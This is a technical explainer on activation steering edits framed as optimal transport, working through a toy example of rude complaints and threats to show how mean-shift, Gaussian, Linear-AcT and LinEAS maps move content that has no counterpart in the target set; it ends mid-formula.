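# What activation edits do when source behaviors have no counterpart in the target

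## Activation edits, transport and domain adaptation: the background

An activation edit changes a language model's internal state while the model is running, to move its output from one behavior toward another, such as from rude to polite or from toxic to harmless. Researchers also call the technique activation steering or representation engineering. To build an edit, they collect texts that show the unwanted behavior (the source) and texts that show the wanted one (the target), record the model's internal state on both, and look for a rule that turns source states into target states. Many recent rules are designed to give the edited source states, taken together, the same distribution as the target states. This means every source state is mapped into the target distribution, even if it comes from a text with no counterpart in meaning in the target set. For example, a rude complaint can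 become a polite one, but it is much less clear what a threat should become if the target set contains no polite threats.

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from two older fields, optimal transport and domain adaptation. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning concerned with making a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another.

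### Activations and edits

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a word or less, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a list of numbers for the token, and the next layer takes that list as its input. These lists are the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them for lay readers as the long lists of numbers between a model's input and output words. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes each activation by layer, component within the layer and token position. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers, the activation that leaves a layer has 2,304 numbers. A comment of 50 tokens therefore gives 50 points in a 2,304-dimensional space at every layer, and an activation edit is a rule for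 moving those points.

The work has two steps, which Wehner and colleagues call identification and control. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026), a study of toxic language, illustrates the first. Makarov ran 2,000 online comments labeled toxic and 2,000 with no toxicity label through the model and recorded the activations at one layer, which was the middle layer in the main experiments. Each token in a comment has its own activation, so Makarov had to choose what to count as a single data point. He tried the average over a comment's tokens, a sample of up to 16 separate tokens, and the last token alone. The simplest edit to fit to such data is the mean shift, which adds the difference between the average target activation and the average source activation to whatever the model computes.

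The second step happens during generation. When the model reaches the chosen layer, the edit replaces the activation x with x + αd(x), where d(x) is the push that the rule prescribes at x and α is a strength set by the user. The later layers continue from the new activation, and the process repeats at the next token. In Makarov's experiments, the edit acts on prompt tokens as well as generated ones. The edit doesn't change the weights, the numbers set by training, so switching it off restores the original model exactly.

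Some edits change only some activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activation when playing various characters from its average activation as an ordinary assistant, which gave them a direction in activation space. To keep the model in its assistant character, they moved any activation outside the normal range along this direction back to the edge of the range and left the others unchanged. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without degrading the model's capabilities.

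### Why people edit activations instead of retraining

The usual way to change a model's behavior is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the desired behavior. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computation. It also alters the weights for every later use, which can unintentionally damage other abilities, as Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. A few hundred sentences are often enough to fit an activation edit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists similar advantages: less data, no change to the parameters and little extra computation when the model runs.

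The effects can be large. On 1,000 prompts from a collection known to draw toxic continuations, Rodríguez and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's share of toxic output from 4.17% to 0.56%. The edit also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 53.1% to 51.3%.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) still favors fine-tuning for changes that should be global and lasting, and activation edits for changes that are local, conditional or temporary. It also warns that a model often stores several concepts in overlapping directions, so an edit aimed at one disturbs another.

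That warning applies directly to the use that matters most here, changing a text's tone without altering its content. Apple gives the example of a user who wants to do this in a summary of the transport work for general readers, which has the same title as the paper, and names impolite and polite language as a possible source and target. Content here means what a text tells or asks its reader. If the text is a complaint, for example, an edit for politeness succeeds only if the result is still a complaint about the same thing.

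### Distributions, and maps that carry one onto another

If the source texts yield n activations, their empirical distribution μ puts a mass of 1/n on each of these points, so that the total is 1. We write ν for the distribution of the target activations.

A map T sends each point x to a point T(x). Moving every point of the source distribution μ this way, along with its mass, gives a distribution called the push-forward of μ, written T#μ. Its mass in any region is the total mass of the source points that T sends into that region (Nguyen, 2025, *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*). T carries μ onto the target distribution ν when T#μ = ν, which means that T#μ and ν have the same mass in every region.

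Carrying the source onto the target requires much more than matching their averages. Take two source points on a line, at 0 and 2, and two target points, at 4 and 10. The averages are 1 and 7, so a mean shift adds 6 to both source points, moving them to 6 and 8. The averages now match, but neither point lands on a target point. A map that sends 0 to 4 and 2 to 10 carries the source onto the target. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) notes that when an edit is used to shorten a model's reasoning, a single vector likewise aligns only the means of the verbose and concise activations.

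Rodríguez and colleagues argue for the stronger match because models are brittle, and a constant shift can push activations into regions that did not occur in training, with unpredictable results. If the edited activations are distributed like real target activations, the later layers receive familiar kinds of input. This is a good argument about fluency and stability, but it does not by itself settle whether a given activation has ended up at the right target activation. The condition T#μ = ν applies to the whole collection, so it also holds if T sends complaints to the places of thank-you notes and vice versa, provided the masses agree.

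### Transport plans and the cheapest plan

Maps have a technical weakness, which is that they cannot split a point. If all the source mass sits at one place and the target has half its mass at each of two places, no map carries the one onto the other. A transport plan removes the difficulty. It is a table whose entry πᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from source point i to target point j, and one row may have several entries above zero. If source point i has mass aᵢ and target point j has mass bⱼ, the entries must satisfy

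- πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j,
- Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every row i, so that all the mass of each source point leaves,
- Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every column j, so that each target point receives exactly its own mass.

Transport under these conditions is balanced. (Partial transport, which moves only some of the mass, relaxes the last two.)

Usually many plans qualify, and the optimal transport problem is to find the one with the lowest total cost, Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ), where c(x, y) is the cost of moving a unit of mass from x to y. The cost throughout is the squared distance, ‖x − y‖².

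To see the effect of squaring the distance, suppose the source points lie at 0 and 1 and the target points at 2 and 3, with mass 1/2 on each. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 costs ½·4 + ½·4 = 4. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 costs ½·9 + ½·1 = 5. With plain distance, both plans would cost 2, but squaring makes one long move and one short move cost more than two medium ones. In *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015) chose the squared distance because it gave the best results on average in their experiments, and they note that other costs may suit other data.

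The transport problem always has a solution when the two sets of points are finite and have equal total mass. Whatever the points are, one valid plan is to spread each source point's mass over all the target points in proportion to their masses. The existence of a solution is therefore no evidence that the two sets of texts match in meaning. An optimal plan is evidence of a match only to the extent that distance between activations tracks difference in meaning.

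Several recent edits are based on this problem. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026), which edits models that control robots from images and instructions, looks for the plan between undesired and desired activations with the least total squared distance. Makarov first groups the activations into clusters, up to 32 on each side, and then computes a plan between the cluster centers. This shrinks a table with some 30,000 rows to one with 32. Both methods add a term that favors plans that spread their mass. The term speeds up the computation but also blurs the plan. If it is strong enough, every source cluster goes to nearly the same mixture of all the target clusters. A plan covers only the points used to fit it, so an edit also needs a rule for new activations.

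### Domain adaptation

Researchers working on classifiers met a closely related problem before anyone edited language models this way. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) gives the example of someone who has movie reviews labeled positive or negative and wants to classify unlabeled book reviews. The movie reviews are the source domain and the book reviews are the target domain. A classifier trained on the movie reviews may misclassify book reviews because people praise books in different words.

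The common remedy is to align the features, the internal numbers that the classifier uses, across domains. Ganin and colleagues train a network with two classifiers on the same features. One predicts the label, and the other predicts which domain an example came from. Training adjusts the features so that the first classifier is accurate and the second is not. The hope is that a rule learned on movies will also work on books if the features are similar in both domains.

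The theory behind this hope, which Ganin and colleagues take from earlier work by Ben-David and others, bounds the error on the target domain. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, the bound is the sum of

1. the error on the source domain,
2. a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart,
3. a term at least as large as the smallest combined error that any single classifier achieves on both domains.

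Alignment aims to reduce the second term. It doesn't ensure that the third is small, and if no single classifier does well on both domains, the bound guarantees little about error on the target.

Courty and colleagues use transport instead. They compute the optimal transport plan from source points to target points, move the labeled source points accordingly, and train a classifier on the moved points. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) similarly explains that the moved source samples resemble target samples, so a classifier trained on them should suit the target. This requires the labels to remain correct after the move. Courty and colleagues therefore assume that P_s(y | x) = P_t(y | T(x)), meaning that the probability of label y at a source point x equals its probability in the target domain at T(x), the point where x lands. Matching the two distributions does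 not make this assumption true, so they add a term to the objective that keeps source points with the same label together.

In activation edits, behaviors correspond to domains and content corresponds to class labels. For example, rude text and polite text are two domains, and "complaint" and "threat" are labels. A transport that preserves labels corresponds to an edit that changes the tone of a message but not its content.

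The parallel is inexact in two ways. First, Courty and colleagues have labels for the source points, whereas Makarov's fit uses only the division into toxic and non-toxic and has no labels to separate a threat from an insult. Second, Courty and colleagues train a new classifier after moving the points. When a language model's activations are edited, its later layers are already fixed and process each activation according to where it lies.

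### A running example with two axes

The rest of the discussion uses an example small enough to work by hand. Each text is a point in a plane. The horizontal axis is content and the vertical axis is tone, with 0 for rude and 3 for polite.

| Set | Kind of text | Share of the set | Position (content, tone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rude complaints | 60% | (0, 0) |
| Source | Threats | 40% | (4, 0) |
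| Target | Polite complaints | 80% | (0, 3) |
| Target | Thank-you notes | 20% | (10, 3) |

The target texts include no polite threats, which would lie at (4, 3), and the source texts include no thank-yous. An edit that changed only tone would move every source point straight up by 3.

The coordinates are invented, but the mixture is less artificial. Makarov notes that comments labeled toxic include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups, though the study did not check whether these kinds occupy separate regions of activation space. Real models also don't have one axis for content and another for tone. In the closest measurement, Lu and colleagues found that the main directions along which a model's characters differ account for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in its activations, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest probably holds information about content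 and syntax.

A balanced plan for the example has four entries, one for each pairing of a source group with a target group. The row for rude complaints must add up to 0.6 and the row for threats to 0.4, while the columns for polite complaints and thank-you notes must add up to 0.8 and 0.2. The threats, which make up 40% of the mass, must therefore be mapped to polite complaints, thank-you notes or a mix of the two.

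## What it means for a behavior to have no counterpart

The threats in the example have no counterpart in the target set. "No counterpart" can describe several situations that call for different remedies. The target set may have no text of a given kind, or too little of it. Or it may contain such text, but the edited activation lands far from all of it.

### Four cases

Exact definitions need notions of content and nearness. Suppose we sort all the texts by content, ignoring the behavior that the edit should change. Let p(c) and q(c) be the shares of source and target texts with content c. For nearness, we choose a radius r, such as the distance within which 95% of new target texts have a neighbor among the target texts used for fitting.

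| Case | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty region | No target activation lies within r of the point to which the edit moves x | A change of tone alone moves the threats to (4, 3), 4 units from the nearest target texts |
| Missing content | p(c) > 0 but q(c) = 0 | Threats make up 40% of the source, and the target has no polite threats |
| Shortage | 0 < q(c) < p(c) | Threats make up 40% of the source, and polite threats 5% of the target |
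| Unfamiliar input | No source or target activation lies within r of x | A request for a soup recipe reaches an edit fitted to rude and polite letters |

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the support of the class it is supposed to join. The definition of an empty region used here adapts that one. It adds the radius because the support of a finite sample is only a list of points. Whether a region counts as empty also depends on the edit. If a map carries the source exactly onto the target, every source point used for fitting lands on a target point and none lands in an empty region, even though the target still has no polite threats.

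A sample can lack content that exists in the language. If one polite text in a thousand is a threat, a random sample of 1,000 polite texts has a 37% chance of containing none, and more data would fix that. If the sample has some polite threats but too few, the fix is easier, because giving them more weight raises their share. Without such a correction, an exact match in the table's example can send at most an eighth of the threats to polite threats. The sum of these shortfalls over all kinds of content sets a minimum on how much content an exact match must change.

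An unfamiliar input causes a problem when the edit is used, even if the sets used to fit the edit match each other perfectly, because the edit still moves the input's activation. When Rodríguez and colleagues suppress a behavior, they guard against this by leaving unchanged any number in the activation that falls outside the range seen in the source. They check each number separately, so in the running example they would accept an activation at (2, 0), halfway between the complaints and the threats, where there are no source texts.

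### Nearness and content come apart

An empty region and missing content can each occur without the other. An empty region is therefore an unreliable sign of missing content, even though distance is easy to compute and content is not.

Suppose a user applies the tone edit at triple strength. A rude complaint moves from (0, 0) to (0, 9), which is 6 units from the nearest target text. That region is empty even though the target has the relevant content, since 80% of its texts are polite complaints. The overshoot may not affect the output. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the result is unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to whole stretches of a network and call the changes that never affect the output the behavioral null-space. They also measured three common ways of altering activations,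 including adding a difference of means, and found that all three moved activations off their natural distribution, even when they produced the intended behavior with high accuracy.

In other cases leaving the natural region matters, as a small network built by Grant and colleagues illustrates. Inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean shift from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and it makes the network answer A for both B inputs. One unit in the next layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is zero for every natural input. The shift moves the first B input to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where this unit's value is 0.5 and it alone produces the answer A. Grant and colleagues then added a context signal to the network. At signal strengths between 0.75 and 1, the same shift produced a third answer, C, although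 signals that weak don't produce C without the edit, so an edit can pass a test in one context and fail in another.

Language models provide some similar evidence. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of moving activations on questions such as which day is four days after Monday. Straight-line edits moved activations off the curved surface where natural activations lie, and near the midpoint they sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day. Edits along the surface produced outputs closer to natural ones.

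In the reverse case, a target activation is nearby but has the wrong content. A balanced plan produces this when it places the threats exactly on polite complaints, making the distance to the nearest target activation zero. This can also occur without any transport. Two requests that differ by one "not" have opposite meanings, but their activations may still be close together.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) suggests that an edited activation's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to what the edit does. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models, designed so that none of the test prompts would activate them. They then made about 1.4 million edits, for example to switch the model's continuation of "The king from Paris said that" from "he" to "she". By turning the pathways off, they could tell which successful edits had depended on them. They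 compared the distances of these edits with those of successful edits that used the model's own mechanism. If distance were useless for telling the two apart, the edit that depended on a planted pathway would be farther from natural activations in half of all comparisons. On the pronoun task, it was farther in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of pathway, so edits that used the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations. The figure did not exceed 62% on any task. The planted pathways were artificial, and the experiment tested which computation an edit triggered, not whether a text kept its meaning. Still, if distance does not reveal the computation, it is unlikely to reveal whether a complaint has remained a complaint after an edit.

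### Paired and unpaired examples

Researchers can ensure that counterparts exist by writing them. To control the style of generated images, Rodríguez and colleagues used 2,048 image captions as the source and the same captions with added style tags, such as watercolor or anime, as the target. Every source prompt therefore has a target prompt that asks for the same scene, so p(c) equals q(c) for every scene c, and the fitting data can have neither missing content nor a shortage.

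Sets of toxic and non-toxic comments have no such guarantee, because nobody wrote a civil version of each toxic comment. The labeling probably makes the two sets differ in content, since threats count as toxic. In another experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences containing a chosen concept as one set and 700 sentences about other concepts as the other. The edit in that experiment is meant to produce this difference in content.

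Even when pairs exist, fitting by distribution ignores them. Linear-AcT, the main edit of Rodríguez and colleagues, handles each number in an activation separately. It sorts the source values and the target values, matches them in order from smallest to largest, and fits a straight line to the matches. Suppose that three prompts have the values 1, 2 and 3 without the style and 6, 4 and 5 with it. Sorting matches 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, so the fitted rule is "add 3", and every prompt is matched with another prompt's value. A line fitted to the true pairs would be 6 − 0.5a, where a is the source value, so it would slope down instead of up. Because Linear-AcT sorts the values for each number separately, it can also match a prompt with one partner in the first number and a different partner in the second.

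Pairing still helps a method that ignores the pairs, because it gives the source and target the same mix of content. In the running example, the mean shift is (0.4, 3), and the 0.4 comes only from the different mixtures of texts. If every source text had a polite version in the target, the mean shift would be (0, 3). The method still loses the information about which target text belongs to which source text.

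### Three hard cases

Whether a threat has a counterpart depends on the target behavior. If the target behavior is polite wording, a counterpart exists, such as "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop," and the user can add such sentences to the target set. If the target behavior is harmlessness, the edit should remove the threat itself. No harmless text can have the same content, so more data will not supply a counterpart. The best outcome may then be a refusal or a plain complaint, but either would be new content, and the user should choose it deliberately.

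A news report that quotes a slur describes abuse without abusing anyone, yet a labeler or an automatic filter may mark it as toxic because of the word. If the report ends up in the source, whether it has a counterpart depends on how finely the user divides content. A version that says "a racial slur" instead of the word has the same content for most readers, but not for a court that needs to know exactly what someone said. The edit also acts on single tokens, so the activation at the quoted word might resemble source activations while the rest of the report does not. And if the fitting sets contain only online comments, a news report may be an unfamiliar kind of input.

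Rodríguez and colleagues ran an experiment with image prompts that differed by one object. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when a prompt asks them to leave it out. The source prompts were captions with a request for the elephant added, and the target prompts were the same captions without it. If the elephant's presence is the behavior and the rest of the scene is the content, every source prompt has a counterpart. This division works for a plate of rice and beans with an elephant nearby. It would not work for "a pink elephant reading a newspaper", because the reading cannot stay in the scene once the elephant is removed.

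The test prompts in that experiment, such as a caption followed by "And a pink elephant is missing", belonged to neither fitting set, because the source prompts asked for the elephant and the target prompts never mentioned it. The elephant still faded from the images as the edit's strength increased, so an edit can work on inputs worded differently from those in both fitting sets.

### What the fitting data cannot settle

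Could a better fitting method find the right destination for a threat without ever seeing a polite one? For the corresponding problem in domain adaptation, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that it could not without further assumptions. As with the movie and book reviews, only the source data have labels. The condition of sufficient support requires the source density to be at least some ε > 0 wherever the target has any mass. Under this condition, and if the same input has the same label in both domains, reweighting the source examples recovers the right classifier given enough data. (For an edit the roles are reversed, because the target texts must cover the content of the source.)

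Their main example shows what happens when the source and target don't overlap. Points lie in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target fills the other two. The true label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. In the source, the second coordinate is positive exactly when the first is negative, so either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. If we keep only one coordinate, either one, its values are spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both source and target, so the distributions match perfectly. But in the target, the rule based on the second coordinate is always right and the rule based on the first is always wrong.

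Both solutions have zero source error and a perfect match, so nothing in the data distinguishes total success from total failure. Assuming that some good representation looks the same in both domains does not help, because that is already true here. Choosing which coordinate to keep requires outside knowledge. An edit fitted to complaints also relies on outside knowledge if it assumes that the same shift makes threats polite. That assumption may be sensible, but the only direct way to check it is to look at some polite threats.

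A close match between distributions is not evidence of overlap either. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems and find that the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between distributions, was larger when the source covered the target completely than when it did not. Their own measure, which counts only target mass where the source has little mass, was 0 for the covered problem and 0.33 for the other.

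They also derive a new bound on the target error, with terms for the reweighted source error, the lack of support, and the information lost when inputs are turned into features. The last term depends on target labels, so nobody can compute it from the available data. It is zero if the features are invertible, meaning the original input can be recovered from them, but invertible features cannot create overlap where there was none. Invertibility has a related limit for activation edits. Adding a fixed vector is invertible, but the later layers do not subtract it, so an edit can preserve all the information in an activation and still change what the model writes.

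In an experiment with handwritten digits, Johansson and colleagues kept all ten digits in the source and removed one after another from the target. As they did so, a network trained to make the two domains indistinguishable became steadily less accurate on the target. When they kept the network's features fixed and refitted only the final classifier on target labels, accuracy came close to that of a network trained on target labels throughout. The features still contained the information about the digits, but the original classifier no longer suited them. Editing a language model's activations does not include a similar refitting of the later layers.

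### Activations that no prompt produces

An edited activation can also lack a counterpart in the sense that no prompt would have produced it. Work on this question starts from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof assumes that the model's components are real-analytic (very smooth functions), that its initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, and that training takes finitely many gradient steps. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same activation. Even paraphrases therefore have different activations, so exact equality cannot be the test of whether two activations have the same content.

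Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask the opposite question. A map is surjective if it reaches every point of its output space. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they reach only separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation would have to hit one of these points exactly. For edits that add a vector at every token, they prove three results, each with probability one:

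- Adding a random vector never gives an activation that some prompt produces.
- The same is true of a difference of means, if each of the two sets contains at least two prompts.
- If someone chooses the vector to force a match with another prompt at one token, the match fails at the next token.

The proofs all use the fact that, for two given prompts, the squared distance between the edited activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Constructing one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero therefore rules out the first case.

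The result for differences of means also assumes that the fitting prompts vary in length and that the prompts in a set never all have the same token at the same position. Mishra and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic. However, chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing markers, which violates the second assumption. The counting argument suggests that the conclusion would still hold in that case, but the proof as written does not cover it. The proof also does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory.

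The experiments used two steering vectors, one for refusal and one for persona, on three small models, with ten prompts for each vector. To recover prompts from activations, they used an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered every prompt from natural activations, but on edited activations it always failed at the first token, including in a test with a quantized model. Prompts of other lengths did no better. Putting up to 64 examples of the edited behavior in front of a prompt brought its activations no closer to the edited ones, and in one model the activations moved steadily away.

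Whether an activation is unreachable depends on which inputs are allowed. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that common transformers can produce any output vector if their inputs can be arbitrary vectors instead of the fixed vectors that represent tokens. They note that this does not carry over to ordinary prompts. The unreachable activations are thus gaps between the points that real prompts occupy, and the network's layers can reach them from other inputs.

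Being unreachable does not show that an activation's meaning is distorted. The theorem for random vectors applies even to a vector a billionth of the usual length. Adding such a vector makes the activation unreachable, but because the later layers are continuous, a small enough shift barely changes the next-word probabilities. Mishra and colleagues also found evidence against distortion. When they replaced each edited activation with the nearest one that a token could produce, they usually recovered the original prompt word for word, even at high strengths. This suggests that the prompt's content was still there, although it does not test whether the model's reply respected it. They leave open how close edited activations come to natural ones, which matters more for meaning than whether the two coincide.

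An edited activation can be reachable, meaning that a real prompt produces it, and still lose the original meaning. For example, if an edit replaces a threat's activation with the recorded activation of a polite complaint, the result is reachable but no longer represents the threat.

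## How edits that match distributions move each activation

Where an edit moves the threats' activations in the running example depends on which features of the target distribution it matches. The simplest edit matches only the mean. Others also match the spread, the sorted values or the positions of whole clusters.

On the tone axis, the edits agree. Every source text has tone 0 and every target text has tone 3, so each edit adds 3. They differ on the content axis, where the two distributions have these means and spreads:

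| | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: 60% at 0, 40% at 4 | 1.6 | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| Target: 80% at 0, 20% at 10 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

### Matching the mean

Write m_s and m_t for the source and target means. The mean shift is

T(x) = x + (m_t − m_s).

In the example, the edit adds (0.4, 3) to each activation, which moves the complaints to (0.4, 3) and the threats to (4.4, 3). A polite threat would lie at (4, 3), only 0.4 units from the shifted threats, so the threats keep almost all of their content, even though the nearest target texts are polite complaints 4.4 units away.

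That is partly luck. If thank-you notes made up 60% of the target instead of 20%, the target mean would be 6 and the shift would be (4.4, 3). The threats would move to (8.4, 3), close to the thank-you notes, and the complaints would move to (4.4, 3), roughly where polite threats belong.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical justification for the mean shift. Among affine maps T(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector, that bring the source mean onto the target mean, the mean shift has the smallest average squared movement. The average squared movement equals the squared length of the average movement plus the variance of the movements. Matching the means fixes the first term, and the second is zero for the mean shift because it moves every activation by the same vector. In the example, the mean shift's average squared movement is 0.4²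 + 3² = 9.16, and no edit that matches the means can have a smaller one.

Many older edits are also affine and differ mainly in their constants. In a comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues, activation addition takes its shift from a single pair of prompts, so the result depends on which pair is chosen. A rude complaint paired with a polite one gives the shift (0, 3), which is the change of tone we want. A rude complaint paired with a thank-you note gives (10, 3), which moves threats to (14, 3). Another edit in the comparison replaces selected numbers in the activation with their target means. If it selected the content axis, complaints and threats would both land at (2, 3) and become indistinguishable. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) also treats directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a chosen direction, as a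 special case of an affine map.

### Matching the spread

If two distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the cheapest map from one to the other has a simple formula. For a single number a, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_t, it is

T(a) = m_t + (σ_t/σ_s)(a − m_s).

The map subtracts the source mean from the activation a, multiplies the difference by the ratio of the target spread to the source spread, and adds the target mean. If the spreads are equal, this is the same as the mean shift.

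On the content axis, the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's is 4/1.96 = 2.04. The edit moves complaints to 2 + 2.04 × (0 − 1.6) = −1.27 and threats to 2 + 2.04 × (4 − 1.6) = 6.90. The edited source now has the target's mean and variance, but neither group is at the same position as any target text.

The failure on the complaints is more surprising, because they have a counterpart in the polite complaints directly above them, which make up 80% of the target. The edit still moves them 1.27 units to the side, because the thank-yous widen the target's spread and the map applies the same stretch to every text. Unmatched texts can therefore displace others that would otherwise have had an obvious destination.

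Removing the thank-yous from the target would not fix the problem with the threats. The target's content would then have no spread, so the slope would be zero and every source text would land at (0, 3). The edit would place the complaints correctly but turn the threats into complaints.

### Matching sorted values

Real distributions needn't be Gaussian. In one dimension, the map that minimizes average squared distance still preserves order, sending the source value at each rank to the target value at the same rank. In symbols, T = Q_t ∘ F_s, where F_s(a) is the share of source values at or below a, and Q_t(r) is the target value at rank r.

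The threats occupy ranks 60% to 100% of the source. In the target, ranks up to 80% have content 0 and the rest have content 10. Half the threats should therefore go to 0 and half to 10, which no map can do if all of them lie exactly at 4. If they are instead spread evenly from 3.9 to 4.1, an exact map exists. It sends threats below 4 to polite complaints (0) and threats above 4 to thank-yous (10), so two almost identical threats can end up 10 units apart.

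Linear-AcT avoids such jumps by fitting a straight line to the rank-matched pairs. For n source and n target values sorted in increasing order, its slope and intercept are

- ω = Σᵢ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_s)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_t) / Σᵢ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_s)²,
- β = m_t − ωm_s.

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives a version that also covers samples of different sizes and weights. Each source value and each target value occupies an interval of ranks, and the mass that moves from a source value to a target value is the overlap of their intervals. The slope is then the covariance of the matched values divided by the source variance.

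For the content axis, the overlaps give three matches:

| Source content | Target content | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complaints) | 0 (polite complaints) | 0.6 |
| 4 (threats) | 0 (polite complaints) | 0.2 |
| 4 (threats) | 10 (thank-yous) | 0.2 |

The average product of matched values is 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8, so the covariance is 8 − 1.6 × 2 = 4.8. The slope is 4.8/3.84 = 1.25 and the intercept is 2 − 1.25 × 1.6 = 0. Complaints go to (0, 3), where the polite complaints are. Threats go to (5, 3), halfway between the polite complaints and the thank-yous.

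The least-squares problem requires the source's squares in the denominator of the slope. The first version of the paper by Rodríguez and colleagues misprinted these as the target's squares, but their conference version has the correct formula. With the misprinted formula, the slope would be 4.8/16 = 0.3, which would move the complaints to 1.52 and the threats to 2.72.

Linear-AcT resembles the Gaussian map but stretches activations less. Its slope is the Gaussian slope multiplied by the correlation between the sorted source and target values, so it reproduces the target's spread only if the sorted pairs lie on a straight line. In the example, the correlation is 0.61, and the edited source has variance 6, compared with the target's 16.

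The complaints stay in place because the source has only two content values and a line can pass through the average destination of each, not because the stretch is smaller. With three or more groups, a line usually can't pass through every average destination, so groups with counterparts can be displaced again.

Reweighting the examples also changes where the edit sends each activation. Dixon and colleagues estimate how much each example contributes to the model's representation of a concept and give influential examples more weight. To suppress a concept, they reweight the source examples. If this raised the threats' share of the source weight from 40% to 60%, the slope on the content axis would fall to 0.83 and the threats would land at 3.33. Reweighting only changes how much each existing text counts, so it can't add polite threats to a target that has none.

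### Fitting all layers together

Linear-AcT fits its lines layer by layer, recomputing the activations each time with the earlier edits switched on. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, use the same kind of map, ωa + β for each number, but train the maps for all layers at once. The method is called LinEAS, short for linear end-to-end activation steering. For each number at each layer, its loss is

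(1/n) Σᵢ (a′₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)²,

where a′₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest source value after editing and b₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest target value. This is the cost of the cheapest one-dimensional transport from the edited source to the target. LinEAS adds up these costs over all numbers and layers. An optional penalty pulls ω toward 1 and β toward 0, which leaves many numbers unedited. It spares those numbers for every text, however, and does not exempt a kind of text such as threats.

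For the example's content axis, treated as a single layer, the best LinEAS map is the Linear-AcT line with slope 1.25, which has a loss of 10. But LinEAS sorts the values after editing, so a map that reverses their order can also have a low loss. The line 3.33 − 0.83a sends complaints to 3.33 and threats to 0, and its loss of 13.3 is lower than that of any nearby map. Training that started from no edit, with ω = 1, would reach the line with slope 1.25.

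The reversed solution can also have the lowest loss. Suppose 40% of the target texts are polite complaints and 60% are thank-yous. The line 10 − 2.5a then maps every rude complaint to the thank-yous and every threat to the polite complaints, with zero loss. The best line that preserves order has a loss of 13.3. Linear-AcT cannot produce this reversal, because the covariance of sorted values is never negative.

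In a real model, the later layers add more terms to the loss, and some of them may penalize such an exchange, but none records which source text was mapped to which target text. *LinEAS* (2025), the conference version of the work, describes needing only a small amount of unpaired data as a desirable property of an edit, but such data do not rule out this kind of exchange.

### Using the full covariance

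Maps that treat each coordinate separately can match every coordinate's distribution and still fail to match the joint target distribution. Suppose the source consists of the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the target of (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/2. In both source and target, each coordinate is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Linear-AcT and the coordinate-wise Gaussian map therefore leave both source points where they are, even though neither is a target point.

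To match how the numbers vary together, Singh and colleagues extend the Gaussian map to whole activations. Let Σ_s and Σ_t be the source and target covariance matrices, which list the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. Their map is T(x) = Wx + b with

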